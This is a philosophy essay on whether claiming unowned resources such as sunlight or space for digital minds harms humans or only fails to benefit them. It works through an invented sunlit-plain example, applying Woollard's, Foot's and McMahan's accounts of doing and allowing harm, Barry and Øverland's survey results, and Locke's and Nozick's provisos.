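# Claiming Unowned Resources for Digital Minds: Harm to Humans or Failure to Benefit Them?

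## The question and an example to test it on

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests matter morally in their own right, as a person's do. Such minds would need energy to run and matter for their hardware. Much of both is unowned, including sunlight and distant galaxies. If someone claims some of these resources for digital minds, and humans would otherwise have used them, those humans end up with less than they would have had. Whether the claim harms them or only fails to benefit them is an open question in ethics. The answer matters because most people think that harming someone requires far more justification than declining to help.

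Philosophers developed most of the ideas for answering this question before anyone was considering digital minds. Some of these ideas concern the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Others, which go back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, concern how someone can come to own a thing that belongs to nobody.

### Digital minds and their claims to resources

Researchers define "digital mind" differently. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, restrict the term to computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) has a looser definition, under which a system must meet a number of criteria but need not have experiences. Some philosophers think that even an agent without consciousness could have interests that matter morally, so defining the term by interests avoids prejudging that dispute.

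Such minds are still largely hypothetical. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, and the median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously.

The worry about resources comes from Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which introduced the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. Robert Nozick had already imagined such a being in 1974, a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, since utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce and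 so would seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom dropped the name as pejorative and argued that engineers might one day build such beings.

They describe several ways this could happen. The simplest is that digital minds could have a lower cost of living. They need no houses and catch no diseases, and computer hardware may well become much cheaper to run than a human body. In their illustration, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Speed could widen the gap. Computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a digital mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Digital minds could also soon outnumber humans, because they can be copied quickly and cheaply. More speculatively, designers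 could free them from the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures.

Some of this is less certain than the rest. Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that individual minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would matter much in the near term. Their median estimate was that such minds would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. That doubt doesn't extend to a mind with an ordinary, humanlike life that costs a hundredth as much to sustain as a human's. Such a mind is also a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, and its advantage counts on almost any moral view that gives digital minds some status and considers costs.

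Efficiency can support strong claims to resources, because if one party would get far more good from something scarce, that is at least a reason to let that party have it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a simple utilitarian would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Few people accept that, and many would block it with a side constraint, a moral limit on how people may be treated that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Deontologists, who believe in such constraints, commonly say that people need not give away all their possessions and may not redistribute other people's.

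Shulman and Bostrom reply that constraints of this kind do not make humans safe. They argue that human interests could suffer even with "no deontological violations", since super-beneficiaries might have stronger moral claims to state aid and natural resources. Humans could then defensibly claim less, even though nobody had attacked or robbed them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that fast-growing digital populations may make access to unclaimed resources, especially in outer space, much more important than it is today. They write that existing arrangements of territory and property offer no stable framework, because most future resources are in space.

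### What the constraints leave uncovered

A constraint against harming people would not settle the matter, and the reason depends on what the constraint is for. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) gives one of the clearest accounts of its purpose. In Woollard's example, Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches a hospital. In one case, a boulder blocks his road, and he pushes it down a slope, where it kills a trapped man called Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but drives on to the hospital. Most people think Bob acts wrongly when he pushes the boulder and permissibly when he drives on. He does harm in the first case, by bringing about Victor's death, and allows harm in the second, by not preventing it.

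Woollard's explanation is that a person's body belongs to that person. If others could destroy it whenever they stood to gain more than its owner stood to lose, it would be common property. In her view, the rule against doing harm therefore protects what is properly ours, including belongings as well as bodies. Ownership also affects whether an act counts as doing harm or allowing it. Suppose a parked car stands in the boulder's path and Bob drives it away. Woollard counts this as allowing harm if the car is Bob's, since he only stops sheltering Victor, but as doing harm if the car is Victor's.

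A protection that covers only what belongs to people does not extend to unowned things. Someone who collects sunlight that a village would have used twenty years from now has not touched a villager's body or anything a villager owns. Some libertarians conclude that taking unowned things cannot wrong anyone. *On Original Appropriation* (Vallentyne 2007) quotes Edward Feser's argument for this: to wrong you by acquiring a thing, I would have to violate your right to it, but nobody has a right to an unowned thing, so I cannot have wronged you.

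Vallentyne thinks the argument fails because it conflates using a thing with treating it as one's own. Suppose I water an unowned apple tree, go away, and come back to find you picking the apples. My watering wronged nobody. But if I now drive you off by force, I act as though the tree were mine, and it is mine only if watering and claiming it were enough to end your liberty to pick. Everyone is free to use an unowned tree, but that doesn't settle how easily one person may end that freedom for everyone else. Staking a claim may be enough, or the claim may succeed only if it meets a condition such as the Lockean proviso, which requires leaving "enough and as good" for others. Either view is a substantive moral position that doesn't follow from the fact that nobody owns the tree.

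Vallentyne does not try to prove the proviso in that paper, so his reply reopens the question without answering it. Still, he identifies something people can lose. The villagers do not own the sunlight, but they have a liberty to use it, and a successful claim would take that liberty away.

### Some distinctions

Anyone may use an *unowned* resource, and nobody has a right to exclude others from it. A *jointly owned* resource belongs to a group as a whole, and taking it requires the group's agreement. Vallentyne calls it "a crazy view" that all natural resources start out jointly owned, since nobody could then use anything without some form of collective consent. Others are less dismissive. Whether lunar ground and the deep sea are unowned or jointly owned also has legal consequences.

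*Using* a resource means drawing on it, while *appropriating* it means making it one's own, which leaves everyone else with a duty to keep off. Philosophers disagree about where that duty comes from. In *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, Van der Vossen defends the Lockean view that individuals can create property rights on their own, and elsewhere he has argued that appropriation only changes the facts to which people's existing duties apply. *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* argues instead that the duties are new. On both accounts, other people must now stay away from something they were free to use.

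On the accounts most used in this debate, *harming* someone means leaving them worse off than in some comparison situation, called the *baseline*. *Failing to benefit* someone means not giving them an improvement that one could have given. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) illustrates failing to benefit with Batman, who does not buy Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman has not harmed him. Failing to benefit also differs from allowing harm. Bob allows harm when he lets a boulder that he could have stopped crush Victor, but Batman allows none, because Robin is not harmed.

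Whether an act counts as harm then depends on the baseline, and the obvious candidates lead to different answers. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, first considers the victim's condition before the act. If a doctor slows a patient's decline, the patient is still sicker afterwards than before, so the treatment would count as harm on this baseline. The more popular baseline is how the victim would have fared if the agent had not done that particular act. This gives the right answer about the doctor but the wrong one about a man who chokes someone he would otherwise have dismembered. The choking plainly harms the victim, even though he is better off than he would otherwise have been. Immerman proposes asking instead how the victim would have fared if the agent had done nothing to him.

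### The plain

In this invented example, no person or group owns a sunlit plain that can yield 100 units of power a year with enough collectors. The people of a nearby village now draw 10 units a year. If left alone, they would keep drawing 10 a year until year 20 and 40 a year from then on. Many of today's villagers will still be there in year 20, so the example does not depend on what anyone owes to people not yet born.

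A trustee for a group of digital minds arrives, unarmed and breaking no law. The minds are super-beneficiaries. If Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio held, each unit of power would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. There are three versions of what happens next.

In version A the trustee takes the whole plain, including the 10 units that the villagers already draw. In version B the trustee leaves them their 10 units and permanently claims the other 90. Version C is like B, except that the trustee gives the villagers 15 more units a year, for a total of 25.

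| | Villagers' power per year, before year 20 | From year 20 on |
|---|---|---|
| No trustee | 10 | 40 |
| Version A | 0 | 0 |
| Version B | 10 | 10 |
| Version C | 25 | 25 |

Whether version B harms the villagers depends on the baseline. They have lost nothing compared with the day before the trustee came, but from year 20 they have 30 units a year less than if the trustee had stayed away. If this trustee would have carried out version A had B not been available, B leaves them 10 units a year better off than they would otherwise have been, which parallels the choking case, with electricity in place of violence.

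The wording of version B could easily decide our judgment of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When a second group read the same option as "400 people will die", 22% chose it. Their explanation is that people mind a loss more than a missing gain, and that a change of description can turn one into the other. "The trustee takes 30 units from the villagers" and "the villagers never get their extra 30 units" describe the same event, so a strong reaction to either sentence is weak evidence about version B.

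In Version C, whether a villager gains overall depends on how long they live. For the first twenty years, the villagers are 15 units a year better off than they would have been without the trustee, a total of 300 units. From year 20, they are 15 units a year worse off. On a simple running total, the surplus is gone by year 40, and the deficit grows every year after that. A villager who dies in year 30 has therefore gained overall, while one who lives to year 60 has lost.

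The same three questions show how these versions differ, whether the resource is a water hole, an orbit or a galaxy.

1. What are people using now? In version A the trustee stops a use that is already going on. In B and C the trustee does not.
2. What would people have used later, and when? The villagers would have drawn another 30 units, starting in year 20. Change the date to next week, or to a million years from now, and the figures in the claim stay the same while the case for calling it harm may not.
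3. What does the claimant leave, or pay? In B the villagers keep their 10 units and get nothing for the rest. In C they get 15 units a year, which is more than they have lost for the first twenty years and half of what they have lost in each year after that.

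## A rock in the path of a runaway car: removing protection that nobody owns

The trustee who comes to the plain and puts up collectors leaves the villagers without something that would have served them, but attacks nobody. Philosophers have long argued over such acts, mostly using deadlier examples in which someone removes an object that was about to save a life.

*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015) reviews the book in which Woollard worked out her view and lays out its main cases. In each, Y sits in a car on a slope that ends in a cliff, and dies when the car goes over.

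- Push: X pushes the car, and it rolls off the cliff.
- Stayback: The car is already rolling. X could move a large rock into its path but does not.
- Rock: The car is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it. X takes the rock away.

Almost everyone agrees that X does harm in Push and allows it in Stayback. Rock is harder to classify because X acts, but only by removing an obstacle that happened to be between Y and a danger X did not create. Woollard counts this as allowing harm, but she counts the same act as doing harm if the rock belongs to Y and Y put it there in case the car ever rolled.

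### Why it matters whose rock it is

Woollard builds on the philosopher Philippa Foot's idea that a harm comes at the end of a sequence of events, like the one a coroner describes in a verdict. The push, the rolling and the fall are part of the sequence that leads to Y's death. The lack of a wall at the cliff's edge is a background condition rather than part of the sequence, even though a wall would have saved Y. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm when some fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm when all the relevant facts about that behaviour are background conditions.

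She then needs a way to tell which facts can be part of a sequence. She calls these facts "substantial", and Blair quotes her as saying that they "tell us of some change or addition to the world". Positive facts, that something is the case, are substantial, while negative facts, that something is not the case, normally aren't. In Push every step is positive, so the sequence from X to Y's death is unbroken. In Rock the first step is positive, since X moved a rock, but the move matters to Y only because it leaves no rock in the way. If the car had been too heavy for the rock to stop, moving the rock would have made no difference. The sequence from X to Y's death is therefore broken, because it depends on the negative fact that no rock is in the way.

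If the rock belongs to Y, its absence becomes what Woollard calls "relatively substantial", meaning that it can be part of the sequence leading to this particular harm. Likewise, when Bob drives Victor's parked car out of the boulder's path, the car's absence is part of the sequence that kills Victor. That absence might also let plants grow where the car used to block the sun, but for the plants it is only a background condition. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, Woollard (2019) later explained the exception by our default assumption that other people will leave alone the property we are using, which makes its removal a change in the world and not just an absence.

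The victim doesn't need full ownership. A borrowed car counts as the borrower's for this purpose, because "belonging" in Woollard's sense means only a privileged say over how a thing is currently used. But the victim's claim must rest on something other than need. Woollard illustrates this with a case from Jeff McMahan, in which a man who will be disfigured without an expensive operation seizes a rich man's wallet to pay for it. The owner chases him and takes it back. The owner's action results in the man's disfigurement, but the owner has only allowed that harm, because the man's need did not make the money his.

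In another much-used case, Impoverished Village, your accountant misunderstands you and is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a poor, remote village. You phone to stop the payment, and the villagers die. Most philosophers call this allowing harm. Woollard strengthens the example by supposing that the interest on your savings has been going to the village automatically for over a year and that the villagers have been using it to feed themselves. She thinks that stopping the payments would still only allow harm, since long use of your money does not make it theirs, although you might owe them fair notice.

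She gives a different rule for unowned things in an endnote. The victim's resources include "previously unclaimed natural resources that the victim is obviously using", while unclaimed natural resources that the victim is not using count as the agent's. Using a resource therefore gives people no claim to it against its owner, but a considerable claim against a newcomer. A later endnote seems to conflict with this, because it lists removing a naturally occurring barrier as an example of an act that does not impose on the victim. The two notes are consistent only if the later one is about barriers that nobody is using.

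### The air in a room

Smith walks into Jones's house wearing an oxygen mask and switches on a device that removes all the oxygen from the air. Jones suffocates. Smith has obviously harmed Jones, but only by depriving him of oxygen, and it would be odd to say that Jones owned the oxygen.

Woollard's explanation, as Blair reports it, relies on normal presuppositions, the background assumptions people make without thinking. A negative fact that goes against these assumptions is substantial in its own right. People assume that a room has oxygen in it, so the absence of oxygen is a change in the world. Similarly, audiences assume that actors will appear, so an actor who fails to turn up disappoints the audience and does not merely let them be disappointed. People don't assume that a hillside will have a rock on it, so a missing rock doesn't go against a normal presupposition.

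Blair objects that this makes doing harm depend on what people are used to. He imagines a war zone where armies have for years used bombs that burn up the surrounding oxygen, so suffocation there is no longer surprising. Someone who sets off another such bomb would then only be allowing people to die, which is absurd. He makes the same point with a woman who removes the brake cable from her own car to punish thieves, in a neighbourhood where everyone knows that owners do this. When a thief crashes and dies, she still seems to have done harm.

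Blair reports no reply to these cases, but Woollard's endnote on natural resources offers an answer to the war zone case. The people near the bomb were breathing the air, which is clearly a use of an unclaimed natural resource. On Woollard's account, the air therefore counted as theirs, and the bomber did harm whether or not anyone was surprised. The brake cable case is harder to answer this way, because the cable was the woman's own.

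His next objection did draw a reply. Suppose X pushes Y's car, which sets off a landslide that sweeps away the rock at the bottom, and the car goes over the cliff, killing Y. X has clearly done harm, but the causal chain from the push to the death again runs through the rock's absence. Woollard answered that an act counts as allowing harm only if it matters *solely* through such an absence. If somebody else had moved the rock at the last minute, Y's death would still have depended on X's push in the landslide case, but would not have depended on X at all in the original Rock case.

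Blair responds with the example of a man stabbed in the heart. The man dies because blood stops reaching his brain, and his death depends on the attacker only because that lack of blood does. By the "solely" test, then, the stabbing resembles Rock. Blair suggests that Woollard could fall back on normal presuppositions, but objects that this would fail wherever stabbings are common. Woollard has a simpler answer, which is that the blood and the heart belong to the victim. Belonging explains both the stabbing and the war zone case, which surprise cannot explain.

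### Rival accounts

The simplest alternatives treat every removal of a barrier alike. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot distinguishes starting or sustaining a harmful sequence from allowing one to run its course, and she counts removing an obstacle ("enabling") as a way of allowing. She connects this distinction to people's rights against interference and their rights to goods or services. It usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than withholding help. She observes that we may not take a man's property, though we need not help him keep it.

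One difficulty for this view is that many guns work by removing a barrier. As Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring, and nobody thinks that a gunman merely allows a death. Another difficulty is a case from McMahan, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy pulls the net away, which looks like killing. Samuel Rickless, who defends Foot's classification, replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. He thinks that if a passer-by moves the net to catch five other falling people, we should see that the passer-by only allows the one to die.

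Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett, by contrast, count all such removals as doing harm. Quinn asks whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action. Bennett asks whether most of the ways the agent could have moved would have avoided the harm. Under either test, the enemy with the net is a killer. But both tests also imply that you do harm when you phone your accountant to keep your own money, which few people accept. Bennett can accept this because he thinks his distinction has no moral significance in itself.

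McMahan tries to keep both intuitions. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) he defends the distinction against the charge that it fails to match common moral judgments, while admitting that those judgments may be "not so well grounded as one could wish". He considers who provided the protection, whether it can sustain itself without more from the provider, and whether it has started to work. Withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided it and it either still needs something from the agent or has not started working. The enemy does harm because he did not provide the net, whereas you allow harm because the money is yours and has not yet reached the village.

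Other philosophers don't try to sort these cases into two groups. Matthew Hanser puts them in a category of their own, "preventing people from being saved". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this is morally on a par with allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the agent doesn't own what the victim needs. Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, calls them "denials of resources" and holds that they are morally distinct whether or not they are also doings or allowings, because people have stringent rights over their own persons whatever their society decides, whereas a political society can distribute resources in different ways. Whether a denial is wrong therefore depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is to a great extent a political question.

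Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call their middle category "enabling harm" and define it without mentioning ownership. They ask whether the agent is relevant to the harm because of something the agent did, and whether an unbroken causal process connects that action to the harm. Both answers are yes in Push and no in Stayback. In Rock, X acts, but no process runs from X through the car to Y, so X enables harm. As Woollard reports their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. She objects that their category covers both taking your own car out of a boulder's path and taking the victim's, though she thinks taking the victim's is far harder to justify.

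### What people say about such cases

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested these distinctions on the public in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. They ran three online experiments, each with 240 American participants, in which a cart injures a man called Tom. The Push, Stayback and Remove cases closely follow the ones above, with Remove in place of Rock. In a fourth case, Interpose, John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's way. Each case had two versions, one in which John knew what would happen and could have avoided it without any sacrifice, and one in which he could not have known. Each participant read one version of one case, so 30 people judged each version in each experiment.

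In the first experiment, participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that John should compensate Tom.

| Case | John knew? | Chose "allowing" (of two options) | Chose "enabling" (of three options) | Agreement that John should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
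| Push | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push | No | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback | No | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose | No | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove | No | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

When people had two options, their answers about the removed rock fell between those for Push and Stayback. The share choosing "allowing" ranged from 37% to 80% depending on what John knew, although his action was the same. On compensation, people treated a knowing remover almost like someone who had pushed the cart, and an ignorant one like someone who had failed to stop it. Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should work with three categories.

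The results show that people find removals hard to classify, but they are weaker evidence that "enabling" is a distinct kind of act. When John pushes the cart without knowing about Tom, more than half of the participants called it enabling, though Push is the model case of doing harm. When John knowingly removes the rock, the 30 participants split almost evenly, with 11 choosing enabling, 10 doing and 9 allowing. People may choose the word partly to express how much they blame him. The experiments also left out the factor Woollard cares about most, since no version mentions who owned the rock or whether Tom was relying on it.

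### The accounts applied to the plain

None of these philosophers discusses the plain, so the verdicts below come from applying their accounts to it. To make the cases comparable, suppose that the villagers use the power for heating and that by year 20 the winters will be harsh enough to require 40 units. The cold then corresponds to the runaway car, and the power corresponds to the rock.

| Account | Version A (trustee takes all 100 units) | Version B (trustee leaves the 10 in use) |
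|---|---|---|
| Foot, Rickless | Allowing | Allowing |
| Quinn, Bennett | Doing | Doing |
| McMahan | Doing | Doing, if blocking a future protection counts as withdrawing it |
| Woollard | Doing, because the villagers are using the power | Allowing, because nobody is using the rest |
| Hanser | Preventing people from being saved, and worse than allowing | The same |
| Hall | Denial of resources, to be judged by who has a right to them | The same |
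| Barry and Øverland | Enabling | Enabling |

Only Woollard's account clearly separates the two versions, and it does so through a single clause in an endnote. But the endnote does not say how to divide a resource into the part in use and the part not in use. If the resource is the plain, the villagers are obviously using it in both versions, and the trustee does harm in both. If the resource is each unit of power, the villagers are using 10 units and have no claim on the other 90.

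Normal presuppositions could also support classing version B as doing harm. The villagers probably assume that the sun will go on shining on open ground that anyone may use, and closing the plain to them in year 20 would violate that assumption. But Blair's war zone shows the problem with relying on presuppositions. If trustees routinely claimed such plains, villagers everywhere would come to expect it, and each new claim would count as less of a harm than the last. A theory on which a practice becomes easier to excuse as it becomes more common is a poor guide to the first claims on a new kind of resource.

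For version A the classification could settle whether the trustee acts permissibly. If taking the villagers' 10 units only allows harm, the trustee resembles Rickless's passer-by, who moves a net from under one falling person to catch five. A large enough benefit to the digital minds might then justify it. If it is doing harm, a constraint stands in the way, and the size of the benefit may not be enough. (The comparison with the net also assumes that the digital minds would perish without the power. If they would only live better with it, the trustee's case is much weaker.)

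Who takes the plain may also matter. Barry and colleagues suggest that the reasons against enabling harm are similar to the reasons against allowing it when an agent shifts a burden from one group to another, but stronger than the reasons against allowing it when agents shift a burden from themselves to someone else. A neutral trustee might then have more latitude to take the plain than digital minds taking it for themselves. Their survey is less informative here, because the John who knew about Tom could have left the rock alone without losing anything, whereas the digital minds would lose a lot by leaving the plain alone.

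A trustee might argue that a rival claimant was a day behind and would have taken the plain anyway. A case of Frances Howard-Snyder's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts against this defence. An SS officer tortures a man to death, but if he had stayed at home, a colleague would have done exactly the same. The officer still killed the man. Woollard agrees that such backups don't turn doing into allowing. Blair doubts that her account can explain why, because it requires some link in the chain to depend on what the agent did. Woollard told him that we will find such a link in any sequence if we look closely enough, such as the movement of a finger on a trigger. Blair replied that a sufficiently elaborate backup could duplicate that link too.

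### Harm that depends on property

On several of these accounts, we can't tell whether the trustee does harm until we settle whose sunlight it is. Critics first made this complaint about McMahan. He holds that a life-support machine that runs without anyone's help still needs something from its provider if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that those are just resources the provider may rightfully use. On that reading, McMahan classifies a withdrawal as letting die because it is permissible, so he can't use the classification to explain why it is permissible without arguing in a circle.

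The paper gives a real case in which the choice between the labels "killing" and "letting die" mattered. In 1993 the British Law Lords allowed doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state, and treated the removal as letting him die. By the paper's definition, which doesn't refer to rights, the doctors caused his death because they changed his situation from having a tube to having none. If the judges had accepted that description, they would have had to explain how removing the tube differed from actively killing a patient, which the law forbids. In the paper's view, the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, so the label need not match what is permitted.

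Woollard accepts that her distinction depends on moral facts and thinks that it should. On her view, doing harm is fundamentally a kind of intrusion, and whether I intrude on you depends on whether the thing I affect is yours. She can also avoid the crudest form of circularity. Knowing that Victor bought or borrowed a car is enough to know that it is his, without first deciding whether Bob may drive it away in an emergency.

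But an unowned plain has no such history. Nobody bought it, lent it or inherited it, and the villagers' only connection to it is that they draw 10 units from it. Woollard counts it as a merit of her argument that it works with any account of what belongs to whom, and she observes that disputes about doing and allowing are often really disputes about belonging. This causes no trouble for bodies and parked cars, because people mostly agree about whom they belong to. But for sunlight that nobody has claimed, her theory gives no answer without a theory of property. Her rule about obvious use is a small part of such a theory, and she does not defend it at length.

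Accounts that avoid property have the opposite problem. Quinn and Bennett can classify the trustee's act without knowing who owns the plain, but their tests give the same result for a thief and for a man who recovers his own wallet. Barry and Øverland's causal tests don't distinguish those two either. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has to consider ownership later, when deciding how much justification the act requires.

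In some cases, there may also be no fact of the matter about whether an act does harm or allows it. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, argues that when people classify an act as doing or allowing, they draw on expectations about both what usually happens and what people ought to do. On this view, the label is morally relevant because it includes those moral considerations, but when people's expectations differ, neither side has to be mistaken. Colombo recommends looking in such cases at the features people disagree about. For version B, that would mean asking what claim the villagers have on power they do not yet use, rather than arguing over the word "harm".

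Locke's theory of property makes the circularity worse. If the trustee's claim to the 90 units succeeds, the trustee owns the plain from then on, and refusing to share it in year 20 looks like refusing to send your own income to the poor village, which at most allows harm. If the claim fails, the trustee is fencing people out of a place they are free to use. So whether the trustee does harm depends on whether the claim succeeds. But on many Lockean views, a claim succeeds only if it does not harm others. If "harm" there means doing harm, we can't answer either question without first answering the other.

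A Lockean can avoid this problem by leaving the idea of doing harm out of the condition and asking only whether the claim leaves others with enough, or whether it leaves them worse off than some chosen baseline. Property can then be defined first, and the theory of doing and allowing harm can build on it, but the choice of baseline must settle much of what ownership settled before.

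## The only water hole in the desert: leaving enough and as good

Most theories of appropriation build on a condition in the fifth chapter of John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689), that people who take something from the commons must leave enough and as good for others. Locke believed that God gave the world to everyone in common, and that at first nobody had a private claim to any part of it. But an apple can't nourish anyone until somebody takes it, so there had to be some way for common things to become private. Locke argued that labour makes them private. People own their bodies and their work, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field joins something of their own to it, and others may no longer take it. He thought this didn't require anyone's agreement, because people would starve if they had to wait for the consent of all mankind before eating.

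Locke states the condition in section 27: labour gives a person a title "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". In section 33, he explains why such taking is harmless. A man who drinks from a river, however deeply, leaves the next man a whole river of the same water, so he "does as good as take nothing at all". Locke makes the same point about land in section 36, where one man's plot still leaves his neighbour room for another as good and as large.

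Under a separate rule against waste, people may take only what they can use before it spoils. If fruit rots in a man's store, he has taken his neighbour's share, and if grass rots on land he has fenced, anyone else may take the land. Locke expected this rule to keep holdings small, since one man can work and consume only so much. He thought larger holdings came with money, which does not rot.

The rule against waste would hardly restrain the trustee on the plain. Digital minds can multiply until they use all the available power, so none of the 90 units need go to waste. If anything, the rule counts against the villagers, who would have to leave 30 units unused for twenty years to reserve them, so they have to rely on the requirement to leave "enough and as good".

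Widerquist, in *The Problem of Property*, surveys the many readings of Locke's phrase "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others". Some scholars take "at least" to mean that leaving enough may be only one of several ways to make a taking legitimate. Widerquist replies that Locke repeatedly uses words like "injury" and "prejudice", which suggests that he relied on the condition to show why nobody could complain. Whatever Locke meant, he was describing a world with plenty of land, and the condition is much harder to meet when there is not enough for everyone.

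### Scarcity and Nozick's weaker condition

Suppose a valley has 25 plots and 26 settlers, A to Z, who arrive in alphabetical order. When Y takes the last plot, Z has none to take, so Y has broken Locke's condition and has no right to the plot. But then X left Y with nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X broke the condition too. The same reasoning applies to W, V and everyone back to A, who took one plot when 24 others were free. If Y may not take the last plot, it seems that nobody could rightfully take any.

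Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, avoids this argument by distinguishing Z's loss of the chance to own a plot from Z's loss of free use of land that used to be open. A stringent condition would count both losses. Nozick's weaker condition counts only the loss of use, and only if the benefits of the appropriation don't make up for it. Z might do well enough by working for the landowners or trading with them, in which case Y has done nothing wrong and the reasoning that led back to A never begins. Nozick also excludes losses from competition, so I don't break the condition if I appropriate materials, make what you sell and undercut you.

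Someone whose appropriation would leave others worse off may still go ahead if they compensate those people. The compensation only has to make them as well off as they would have been without the appropriation, and doesn't have to include a share of the appropriator's gains.

Nozick applies this condition to a case from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, in which a traveller reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of some others and claims it all. Nozick says the traveller may not claim the water and then charge whatever he likes. He also says that if several people own water holes and all but one dry up, the owner of the last one may no longer charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing wrong in claiming it or afterwards. Likewise, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

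Nozick says that every title carries a "historical shadow" of the condition. On his view, an owner's right to the water never included the power to leave thirsty people worse off than the baseline, so an emergency doesn't have to override that right. He makes one exception in a footnote, where he says the situation "would be different" if the last hole survived because its owner took special precautions, presumably because without them there would be no water for anyone to lose.

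Someone can therefore acquire a valid title that later weakens. If the winters turn harsh in year 20 and the villagers have no other source of power, the trustee resembles the man with the last water hole. (In a case about a remedy found in a remote place, Nozick also suggests that some titles should weaken simply because time has passed.) Whether the trustee then owes the villagers anything depends on how well off they would otherwise have been, and Nozick is unclear about what "otherwise" means.

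### A world without property, or a plain without an owner

One reading compares people's situation with a world in which nobody had ever owned anything. It is lenient towards appropriators, because such a world would probably be very poor. Milburn, in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, argues that Nozick intended this reading. People in that world would still have advanced beyond the Stone Age, though slowly. The test also applies to each person separately, so large gains for most people can't excuse leaving anyone worse off than they would be in that world.

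The strict reading changes much less. It compares people's situation with what it would be if this one resource had stayed open to everyone and the rest of the property system were unchanged. Vallentyne states Nozick's condition this way, though he acknowledges other interpretations.

Nozick's text supports Milburn's reading well. Nozick asks whether "a system allowing appropriation and permanent property" makes people worse off, then immediately lists how such systems benefit everyone, such as by putting resources in efficient hands and giving unpopular people more places to look for work. This list would be irrelevant if only the effects of a single appropriation counted. Nozick also believed that a free market would practically never break his condition, whereas the strict reading would forbid most appropriation of scarce things. His examples of violations, such as one person owning all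 the drinkable water, are matters of life and death, and he never worries about someone owning all the emeralds. According to Milburn, Vallentyne has dismissed Nozick's phrase about "a system" as a slip.

Another of Milburn's arguments, taken from Joachim Wündisch, is less convincing. Two people run logging businesses, and a third person claims a forest of her own. Timber prices fall, and the loggers are worse off than if she had left the forest alone. It would be strange to make her compensate them, which seems to count against the strict reading. But Nozick already excludes losses from competition, and a strict reading can keep that exclusion.

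To apply the two readings to the plain, suppose that in a world without property the villagers would have had 8 units of power a year, because few people would have put much effort into developing collectors.

| Baseline | What the villagers would have had | Version A (they get 0) | Version B (they get 10) | Version C (they get 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: no private property anywhere | 8 units a year | Fails, 8 short | Passes, 2 above | Passes, 17 above |
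| Strict: this plain stays unclaimed | 10 units a year, then 40 from year 20 | Fails, 10 short and later 40 short | Level until year 20, then 30 short | 15 above until year 20, then 15 short |

On the lenient reading, the trustee may permanently claim the 90 units in version B and owes the villagers nothing. Version A violates the condition, but compensation can make up for a violation, so the trustee could take the whole plain and give back 8 units a year. The villagers would then have less power than before the trustee came, even though the trustee had met the condition. The lenient reading therefore doesn't fully protect even what people are already using.

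On the strict reading, the trustee would have to make up 30 units a year from year 20 in version B and another 15 in version C. In version C, the trustee might argue that the surplus from the first twenty years should count towards the later shortfall. Nozick doesn't say whether compensation works year by year or over a lifetime.

Even on the strict reading, the trustee could keep 60 units for good, because the villagers would never draw more than 40, and could use another 30 until year 20. On the lenient reading, the trustee could keep 92. From year 20 on, whether the trustee can keep the other 32 units a year, almost a third of the plain, depends on the choice of baseline.

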